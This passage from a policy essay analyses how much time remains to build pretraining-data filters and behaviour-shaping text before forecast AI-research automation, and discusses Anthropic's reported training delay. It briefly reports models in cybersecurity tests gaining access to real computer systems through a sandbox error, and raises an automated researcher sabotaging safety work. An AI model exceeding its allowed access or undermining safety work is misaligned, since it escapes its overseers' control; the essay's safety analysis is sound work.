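| Filtered, if they replace only part of it | 35% | 55% |

With tools, the filter would lower the model's score by 2 points in one case and 25 in the other, but a test without tools would give the same result in both. A 2-point drop would support Wei's view that filtering gives too little protection against misuse, while a 25-point drop would be a strong argument for filtering. The tasks should be practical ones designed by experts, because a model with tools can look up most textbook answers in seconds.

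The developer would have to repeat the comparison with filters of different breadth and measure how well the model does useful scientific work each time. If a narrow filter lowered the hazardous score by 25 points and the ordinary biology score by one, Wei's objection about the harm to science would be much weaker. If the same protection lowered the ordinary biology score by 15 points, he would be largely right, at least for a model that everyone uses.

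Results at several model sizes would also help. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text became more effective as models grew, but they tested the models on prediction and exam questions, without search tools. A developer could show whether the trend continues with search tools by publishing results for models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. For open-weight models, the results should include how much training restores the missing skill and how hard it is for an attacker to find suitable training text.

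Developers might object that such figures are commercially sensitive or would help attackers, but they could publish the scores without the tasks or the filtered documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their pretraining loss, which competitors can also use. According to thezvi, Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The two figures are comparable because both companies tokenize text the same way.

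A trusted organisation could hold a set of hazardous biology texts and let developers measure their base models on it under similar conditions. If a model predicts general text well but predicts these texts unusually badly, its filter probably worked. The measurement would take little computing power and no second training run. However, it would show only what the base model had learned, so someone would still have to test what the finished model could do with a search tool.

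## Calculating the research time that remains

Experiments on a safety measure can help a particular model only if researchers finish them before the developer has to settle how it will train that model. The time left for this work is the effective research time:

$$R = D - t - L$$

$D$ is the date by which a model built with the measure must be in use, $t$ is today's date and $L$ is the lead time. If the remaining research time $R$ is zero or less, the measure will not be ready in time for that model, even if it works well.

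### Estimating the lead time

The lengths in this table are assumptions for a filter in a large commercial run.

| Step | What happens | Assumed length |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The developer decides to use the filter and runs it on its data | 1 month |
| Data freeze to start | Staff finish the data mixture and prepare the cluster | 1 month |
| Pretraining | The base model trains | 3 months |
| Post-training and evaluation | The base model becomes an assistant or agent, and staff test it | 3 months |

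The total is eight months. Without the month for adoption, it matches the seven months to internal use in the earlier example.

Three months is a reasonable guess for pretraining, since the main Llama 3 run took at least 67 to 75 days. The first two steps may take less than two months, since Mathur reported at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic was still improving its pretraining data, with its next run due in January. Smaller projects can be much faster. Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to a finished model, so even with two months of preparation, its lead time would have been just under four months.

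### An example with a deadline in March 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system would help build its successors, so a fault in it could affect every later model. Suppose a safety team wants its filter in the automated researcher from the first day of internal use. There are 15 months between 1 December 2026 and 1 March 2028. Subtracting the 8-month lead time leaves $15 - 8 = 7$ months for research, so the team has to finish by 1 July 2027.

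A post-training method might need one month for adoption and one for a last round of training and tests. With a lead time of two months, it has 13 months of research time and a deadline of 1 January 2028. The longer lead time of the pretraining method therefore costs

$$\frac{13 - 7}{13} \approx 46\%$$

of the time that the post-training method has.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed steps. With Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining and nine days of post-training, the team would lose about 19% of its research time. If a new architecture needed three more months of preparation, the team would lose 69% and have only four months left.

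The deadline is uncertain too. In another statement of its goals, OpenAI says only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. Models could reach that point gradually, in which case earlier models would already have influenced their successors by then, and the safety team should choose an earlier $D$.

### Earlier and later forecasts

The percentage loss falls quickly as the deadline moves later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave mid-2030 as Eli Lifland's median date for an automated coder. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If $D$ is June 2030, the pretraining method has 34 months and the post-training method has 40, a loss of 15%.

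Lifland made that forecast in April 2026 and now expects much earlier dates. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

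This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, but their forecast for it is now earlier than Lifland's April median for the coder. The team would have four months to finish a filter if the model came into use at the end of 2027, and would already be too late if it came into use before August 2027.

There are good reasons not to rely on 2027 alone. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical, citing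 OpenAI's internal data in which the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts imply.

Some forecasts are much later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an eight-parameter model, which its developer built partly because the 33-parameter AI Futures model was so complex. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that most of the panel agrees it exists before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AI could automate AI research well before it met that definition, so 2050 is a very late choice of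 $D$.

The table uses the same lead times as before, eight months and two months. If a source gives only a year, $D$ is in June of that year, except for the 2027 forecast, for which $D$ is 1 December.

| Forecast | $D$ | Pretraining method | Post-training method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | December 2027 | 4 months | 10 months | 60% |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | 7 months | 13 months | 46% |
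| Automated coder, April median (AI Futures Project) | June 2030 | 34 months | 40 months | 15% |
| 99% automation of AI research (METR) | June 2032 | 58 months | 64 months | 9% |
| AGI, experts' median (Forecasting Research Institute) | June 2050 | 274 months | 280 months | 2% |

The experts' forecasts may be too slow, at least for the near future. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

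Uncertainty about $D$ can outweigh the difference in lead time. METR found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures model could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The loss would be 38% if $D$ were June 2028 and 2% if it were June 2049.

A safety team also needs to know how long its own research will take. Suppose either method needs ten months of work. The post-training method could then be in use by December 2027 and the pretraining method by June 2028. The longer lead time changes the outcome only if the true deadline falls between those dates, since otherwise both methods are too late or both are in time. Someone who thinks OpenAI will meet its target on schedule should give that six-month window a high probability. The experts forecast a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years until then, a six-month window has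 a probability of only about 1%.

### How many full-scale attempts remain

A developer can adopt a new filter only when it is preparing a run, so the start dates of its runs matter as well as the total time. Suppose it starts training new base models on 1 March and 1 September each year. The dates are invented, but two runs a year is within the likely range for a frontier developer. The timeline uses the lengths assumed above and adds a month for testing each base model's knowledge while post-training begins.

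| Event | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers settle the method | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Data freeze | 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| Pretraining starts | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Pretraining ends | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| Staff finish testing the base model | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
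| Internal use begins | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2028 |

Because the deadline is in March 2028, only the first two runs count. A team that cannot finalize its filter within the next month gets one attempt, in the second run. If the filter fails, the team finds out on 1 January 2028, which is also the last day to finalize a post-training method to replace it.

These dates happen to fit the deadline exactly. If the runs began on 1 April and 1 October instead, the October model would come into use a month too late. The team would have to aim for the April run and finish by 1 February 2027, so its research time would fall from seven months to two. If the team knows only that runs are six months apart, it should expect to lose about three of the seven months, leaving four.

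Overlapping runs also reduce what a team can learn from each attempt. In the timeline, staff finish testing the first base model on the day they must settle the method for the second. They could drop the filter or, if they had stored the documents' scores, change its threshold, but they would have no time to relabel documents and compare new versions of the filter in small runs.

The problem is worse for text about how an AI should behave, because its effect on the finished model may differ from its effect on the base model. The finished model from the first run arrives on 1 September, two months after researchers must settle the text for the second run. The third run is the earliest that could benefit from the result, and it is too late for March 2028.

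For a result to improve a later run, the time between their start dates has to satisfy:

$$\text{interval} \ge \text{pretraining} + \text{testing} + \text{adoption} + \text{freeze to start}$$

For the filter, this is $3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6$ months. For the added text, testing includes all three months of post-training and evaluation, so the interval must be at least eight months.

If the deadline is June 2030, six of the half-yearly runs would produce a model in time, the last starting in September 2029. A team working on added text could use results from the first run in the third, and from the third in the fifth, so it could revise its method twice. If the developer trained a new base model only every March, three runs would produce a model in time, and the team could still revise its method twice. Doubling the number of runs would let the team try more versions but would not give it another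 round of revision.

Researchers can run many smaller experiments without waiting for full-scale results. In their seven months, they may learn about the filter over several rounds of experiments and then make a single attempt at full scale.

### Time after the deadline is not wasted

Calling the difference in lead time a 46% loss can be misleading, because researchers keep working after the data freeze and can apply what they learn to the next run. Over a long series of models, the developer still benefits from all the research, but the longer lead time makes the safety methods in each model's pretraining six months older than those in its post-training.

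Missing the deadline is more serious if one model matters much more than the models after it. An automated researcher could be such a model if it could sabotage safety work or pass its own goals on to its successors. Missing the deadline would be less serious if the developer could detect the model's fault and retrain it before it did much harm.

A team that reuses an existing filter, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, might need almost no time to adopt it. The team would then have another month to improve the classifier, and the loss would fall from 46% to 38%. Even if the improved version came late, the model would still have the older filter.

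The calculation may overestimate the time left, because it assumes that the developer will train a new base model before the deadline. If the developer instead builds the automated researcher through more reinforcement learning on an existing base model, it is too late to filter that model's main training data. Researchers could still improve its post-training until two months before the deadline.

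### Faster research and slower training runs

AI could help safety researchers finish sooner, but it may not shorten a training run by much. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become a more important limit. A successful idea still has to go into one of its core models, which takes a training run.

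AI Futures Project changed its model in August 2026 to include the training needed to apply software improvements, which made very fast progress less likely after the automated coder. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also allowed for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

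Suppose AI doubles the speed of safety research and halves the time for adoption and for preparing the run, but leaves training and evaluation unchanged. The pretraining method's lead time falls from eight months to seven, and the post-training method's falls from two to one and a half. With the deadline still in March 2028:

| | Pretraining method | Post-training method |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time left | 8 months | 13.5 months |
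| Equivalent at the old pace | 16 months | 27 months |

Researchers could do more than twice as much work on either method, but the pretraining method would still have 41% less time.

Faster capabilities research would also bring the deadline closer. In the extreme case, doubling its speed would cut the 15 months to seven and a half. The pretraining method would then have half a month of research time left, 92% less than the six months left for the post-training method. This case is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI may already have allowed for such acceleration when it set its target, and the time needed for training would also slow its progress on capabilities.

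It is hard to tell how strong that brake would be. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If he is roughly right, the deadline depends much less on any single pretraining run than a data filter does.

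### Choosing what to work on first

If a team can still finish a filter before the freeze, the filter's earlier deadline is a reason to work on it before post-training, even if little research time remains.

Suppose a team can staff only one project at a time and wants to develop a filter and a better form of refusal training, each of which takes six months. If it starts with the filter on 1 December 2026, it finishes on 1 June 2027, a month before the filter's deadline. It then finishes the refusal training on 1 December 2027, a month before the refusal training's deadline. If it reverses the order, the refusal training is ready early but the filter is five months late.

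If the filter needed eight months, starting today would be too late to meet its deadline. The team should then do the refusal training first, unless it expects the deadline to be later or thinks the filter would be much more valuable in later models. A short lead time alone does not make a method worth developing, since a post-training safeguard may be a poor use of those months if someone who steals the model can easily remove it.

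Because $D$ is uncertain, it is useful to have an early version of an intervention ready. Zvi argues that a plan is inadequate if it would take too long for an arrival in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later one. For a data filter, the early version could be a blocklist of technical terms, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for their strong filter. A team could use such a list for the next training run, accepting that it would remove a lot of harmless text, and develop a classifier for the run after that.

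## Acting after the data is fixed, or delaying the run

A safety team that misses the data freeze can still change the text the model trains on last, or try to remove knowledge from the finished model. The developer can also delay the run, as Anthropic decided to do in 2026, which postpones the freeze.

### Adding text only in midtraining

Text about how an AI should behave can be added in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, instead of in the main data. Tice and colleagues gave some of their models documents about good or bad AI behaviour only at that stage, and the documents about good behaviour still had a large effect. The documents about bad behaviour had more effect when a model received them only in midtraining, with misalignment scores of 67% before post-training and 42% after it, than when it received them throughout pretraining, with scores of 51% and 21%.

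This may be because less ordinary text followed the late documents, though part of the gap could be chance. Korbak and colleagues' results for a late start and Meta's results for late mathematics questions are also reasons for caution.

Suppose midtraining takes up the last tenth of the three-month pretraining stage in the eight-month example. It begins about nine days before the base model is ready, and the team needs a month before that to get its documents adopted. Post-training and evaluation take another three months, so the lead time is

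$$1 + 0.3 + 3 = 4.3 \text{ months}$$

With a deadline of March 2028, the team could work on its documents until late October 2027 instead of 1 July. The developer that chose its description of good behaviour in January could have revised it until late March, but it changed its mind in June, which would still have been too late.

The developer could then repeat midtraining if it had kept a copy of the model from just before that stage. For the 100-day, $480 million run, repeating the last tenth would take ten days and cost about $48 million, and the developer would also have to redo post-training. That is expensive for a small revision, but much less than the cost of a new base model.

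### A rough filter first and a better one later

Filtering only the midtraining data saves the same 3.7 months but comes too late for most of the hazardous text. The main filters in *Deep Ignorance* covered both stages, so their results can't show how well a late filter would work alone. They do give an idea of how much it would miss. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the first 500 billion tokens and 9.36% in the last 50 billion. If flagged documents were about as long as the others, the share of flagged text that came in midtraining was

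$$\frac{50 \times 0.0936}{500 \times 0.0842 + 50 \times 0.0936} \approx 10\%$$

A model filtered only from that point would already have trained on the other 90%.

A late filter could still weaken skills that depend on specialised text, because developers save much of their best technical material for midtraining. Moonshot's filtered model, for example, did worse on the company's hacking test, although Moonshot had also changed the model's reinforcement learning.

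A better arrangement is to split the filter between the two dates. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter did this by adding the classifier only in midtraining, and it removed about as much knowledge as the strong filter. A developer that copied this design would need only the list of terms by the data freeze and would have 3.7 more months to work on the classifier. It could keep every document flagged by the list out of the main data, then add the harmless ones during midtraining.

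This approach has two problems. First, O'Brien and colleagues also used their classifier to choose replacement text, so a developer without one might have to repeat other documents until the classifier was ready. Second, the list still has to name the right hazards on the first day of the run, because a better classifier in midtraining cannot remove knowledge of a subject the list left out.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

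Most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposed distilling the model after unlearning, which means training a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned one (the teacher).

The developer first applies an unlearning method to the trained model, called the teacher, so that it stops outputting hazardous knowledge, though its weights probably still hold that knowledge. The developer then trains a second model, the student, from random weights on the teacher's outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it should have no hidden hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

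The student's starting weights matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The ordinary model learned to behave like the other, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored its old ability, so its good behaviour on a test was poor evidence that the knowledge had gone.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers tried starting it from a damaged copy of the teacher:

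$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's weights after unlearning, $N$ is a set of random weights like those of an untrained model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to overwrite, and $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair.

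At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, or 1.5 billion tokens in a 15-trillion-token dataset, which could save a developer much of the slow expert work behind a filter. However, these figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as removing Korean from a model that also knew English. The method also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions, but that result is still far from a test on a commercial model.

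Distilling the model from the $480 million run would cost $288 million to $384 million, assuming it takes 60% to 80% of the original compute. If the time falls in proportion, distillation would take 1.8 to 2.4 months, compared with three for pretraining. With a month for adoption and three for post-training, the lead time is about six months, two months less than for a filter. But distillation starts after the original run, so the developer gets its finished model about two months later.

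The method makes more sense for a developer that already plans to distil its large model into a smaller one. Lee and colleagues point out that such a developer only has to add the unlearning step. But the original model keeps its hazardous knowledge, so the distilled model gives no protection if staff use the original for internal research or someone steals it.

### A general model and a version for registered users

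O'Brien proposed making two versions of a model to address the worry that broad filters make it less useful for science. Everyone could use the filtered version, and registered users would get one that had also trained on the removed text.

The developer would have to keep the documents that its filter removed. After pretraining, it would copy the base model, train the copy on those documents mixed with ordinary text, and then post-train both versions. If the filter removed 5% of a 15-trillion-token data set, the copy would train on 750 billion extra tokens, which is 5% of the main run, or about five days and $24 million. The copy might need much less training, since Marosi and Antal found that well-trained models could learn some withheld facts with 1% to 2% of the tokens that a new model needed.

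The filter still has to be ready before the run, so its deadline stays the same. But the developer can use a broader and cruder filter, because the biologists who need the removed knowledge can have it back. The developer can then spend less time before the freeze on fine distinctions between useful and dangerous biology, and can wait until pretraining has finished to decide which documents to restore.

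This would not entirely meet Wei's objection. A student or a scientist at a small company might not qualify for registration, or might not bother to apply. The developer would have to check who its users are and test two models before release. It would also have to protect the version with restored knowledge from theft, as it would an unfiltered model.

The table compares these options, using the same assumptions as before. The times are for internal use.

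| Method | Lead time | Time saved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter before the run | 8 months | None | Needs the whole filter at the freeze |
| Text about behaviour in midtraining | 4.3 months | 3.7 months | The model already has habits from the main data |
| Filter in midtraining only | 4.3 months | 3.7 months | Misses about 90% of the hazardous text |
| Blocklist first, classifier in midtraining | 8 months for the list, 4.3 for the classifier | 3.7 months for the classifier | The list must name the right hazards early |
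| Unlearning, then distillation at full size | 5.8 to 6.4 months | 1.6 to 2.2 months | Delays the finished model and leaves an unsafe original |
| Two versions | 8 months for the filter, 4.2 for the choice of text to restore | 3.8 months for that choice | One version still has the hazardous knowledge |

### Why Anthropic delayed its run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The extra time was mainly for better protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment.

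In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay but gave a narrower reason for it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company told investors it had put off pretraining to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, an explanation that does not include alignment.

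The difference matters because only the alignment work could change what the model learns. Protecting the model against theft involves changes to computers, networks and staff access, not to the training data. If security was the original reason for the delay, the work on the data may have been a good use of time that Anthropic needed for security anyway. Anthropic may also have had both aims from the start and told investors about the one that addressed what it saw as the greater commercial risk.

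The two accounts also describe the length of the delay differently. Tech Trenches quotes "for more than a month" from the prospectus, while the essay gives "at least six weeks". These are compatible, but neither is precise. A move from November to January could mean a delay of 32 to 91 days.

Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, although NDTV's headline describes a halt to training. Postponing is much better for data filtering, because a model stopped halfway through a run would already have trained on half of the text.

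Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. However, the prospectus and NDTV both describe incidents during cybersecurity tests, in which an error left the test environment connected to the internet and four models gained access to real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Neither account links these measures to the pretraining delay, although the incidents make it easier to see why the company might want a higher standard.

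### What happens during the delay

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that they include several of its most senior capabilities leads.

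For pretraining-stage measures, where these people come from may matter as much as how many there are. Someone who has built a pretraining data set knows where in the process a filter would fit and which later steps it would disturb. But many of these people will need a few weeks to become useful in a new field, which is a large part of six weeks.

Besides cleaning the pretraining data to improve alignment, the staff are working on restricted computing clusters, fixing security flaws and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report. Cleaning the data could mean removing text, adding it or both. Because the stated aim is alignment, the work probably concerns the model's behavior more than its knowledge of weapons.

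Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. In a footnote that Slashdot quotes, Amodei expects this research to offset "some (but far from all)" of the delay. A safety team needs the same kind of small run to compare versions of a data set. Whether the six weeks help safety more than capabilities will depend partly on how Anthropic divides its chips between the two, which it has not published.

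The January date is also provisional. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company has not said what result would satisfy it. For alignment, it could have named a maximum score on a test of deception in small models trained on the new data. Without a threshold like this, even Anthropic's researchers may find it hard to tell whether their work is good enough to start the run.

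Anthropic has separately paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve. The pause affects models that already exist, so it comes too late to change their pretraining data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to launches.

### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the old date or the new one. The same objection applies to the end of the delay, because Anthropic alone judges whether its preparations are sufficient. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and now need its chips for their post-training, in which case a gap before the next run would be part of a normal cycle. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover for business as usual would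 be serious enough for an employee to expose.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of mostly hostile reactions, quotes a harsher critic, an X user who thought that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. None of these critics has shown that the delay was false. Anthropic could also have had several reasons, since a company that wants better security may well choose to work on it while its chips are busy.

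The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus, which recorded it five weeks before the essay but doesn't establish its reason or length. An embedded evaluator could confirm more by checking the dated plans for the run against the cluster logs, then publishing only the planned and actual dates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar request in Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of companies deciding case by case.

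A longer delay is not necessarily more useful. An unverified delay can still help, because if Anthropic uses the time to improve its data, the model will be better whether or not outsiders believe the dates. Verification matters more for influencing rivals, who have less reason to slow down if they suspect that Anthropic did not.

### What the delay costs

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to twelve months. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead over that rival and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

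This assumes that the finished model is delayed by the full amount, but Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time. Lifland estimates that such a delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but that estimate is about the overall progress of AI research, which may hardly slow when one company releases a product weeks late.

The share price is also a poor guide to the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, but investors had known about a delay since October, so the price may already have reflected it. Tech Trenches adds that a major index added the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

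Idle chips give an upper limit on the direct cost. For a cluster of 100,000 at the price used earlier, it is

$$42 \times \$4.8 \text{ million} \approx \$202 \text{ million}$$

The real figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic can use its chips for customers, post-training and small experiments during a delay. But it would also lose the revenue from having the model earlier, which may exceed that figure. The prospectus lists this as a risk to investors.

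### What researchers can do in six weeks

Six weeks is enough to improve a filter but not to test it at full scale. The planned run in the earlier example lasts 100 days, so six weeks would cover 42% of it.

A team could complete several rounds with smaller models. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took five days to train on 128 chips, and a developer can train many versions at once. If the staff then need nine days to read the documents that the filter missed, correct the labels and retrain the classifier, each round takes two weeks and three rounds fit within the delay.

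The team could also run larger tests. The biggest models in the scaling ladder described above have 30 billion weights and train on 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At the speed of the Olmo 3 run, training one of them would take about 16 days on 1,024 chips. All six could train at the same time on 6,144 chips. Two rounds would take 32 days and leave ten for corrections, so the team could test a filter, change it and test it again. The planned run would still use about 600 times as much chip time as the biggest of these tests.

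Most of this depends on starting early. Suppose the new run begins on 15 January. If adopting a new method takes a month, and finishing the mixture and preparing the cluster takes another, researchers would have to settle the method by 15 November. Someone who learned of the delay from the prospectus had less than three weeks to do this, and someone who learned of it from the essay was already too late. Anthropic's staff presumably knew sooner. The company was still improving its data at the end of November, so its deadline may be closer to the start of the run than this example assumes.

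The team therefore gains most if it already has a filter that nearly works. It could use the time to lower a threshold, repair the damage to ordinary biology or replace a poor set of documents. A team that still has to agree on how the model should behave, or find experts to label its data, will probably not finish in six weeks.

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In the meantime, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to look for more evidence of alignment. The models intended for release had already been pretrained, so the pause could improve their rewards, monitoring and containment but left any problems in their pretraining data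 in place.

### Waiting after training

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Mathur reports that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the model has cleared the checks for internal use. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and wants a law extending it to 60 to 90 days.

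The wait gives staff time to find a fault before the model can pass it on. A faulty filter would be easier to catch in 60 to 90 days than in 14, since the timetable given earlier allowed a month for testing a base model's knowledge. Neither period is long enough to replace the base model, which takes three months of pretraining and three of post-training. If the tests went badly, the developer would have to keep the model out of capabilities research until it had a replacement, or rely on safeguards outside the base model.

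Tech Trenches doubts that the 14 days will mean much, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check which jobs use the new model. This criticism is fair, but Anthropic could easily address part of it by logging every job that uses the model during those two weeks and showing the log to its embedded evaluators.

### Safety checks before training

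The laws in force mostly apply after a model exists. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report on it. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. A developer can meet these requirements without showing anyone its plans for the pretraining data.

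The European Union's AI Act applies somewhat earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, and it may well know this before the run begins. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing the model, but it does not need the Commission's permission to start the run.

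In August, OpenAI wanted more evidence before it went ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run. This was close to requiring a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Help Net Security reports that the company also has rules for reviewing training in progress. Automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations in which capable models use tools. OpenAI planned to extend its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, across training and deployment, but the plan did not specify a review of pretraining data.

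According to Freedom Bunker's summary of the essay, Anthropic does risk assessments before more powerful training runs, which its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve. The officer is an Anthropic employee, so the check is voluntary and internal.

Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, Constantin reports. According to Mathur, the law would let regulators block training as well as deployment. This is the only proposal here that would clearly give an outside body power over a run before pretraining.

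Anthropic has previously asked for less. According to Tech Trenches, the company was promoting a draft bill in October under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would have been hard to show for a model that did not yet exist, so the draft would have been almost useless for stopping a pretraining run.

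thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that they will have much force. A developer could write a report that meets every requirement and still avoid the awkward questions, and he does not know how to draft a rule that would prevent this. He also notes that Anthropic has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another for its own use. Brivael Le Pogam, a company founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, has the opposite worry. He thinks the proposal gives regulators a great deal of power without saying who would supervise them.

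If a regulator found a serious fault in the data on the day training was due to start, the developer might need two months to adopt a better filter and prepare the data again. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost up to about $290 million, which would give the developer a strong reason to argue that the fault was acceptable.

A review before the data freeze would be easier to act on. The assessors could not test the finished model, but they could ask for the list of hazards, a sample of documents the filter had kept, and the results of small training runs with and without the filter. They could also agree with the developer on which tests the base model must pass before post-training begins, and on what happens if it fails.
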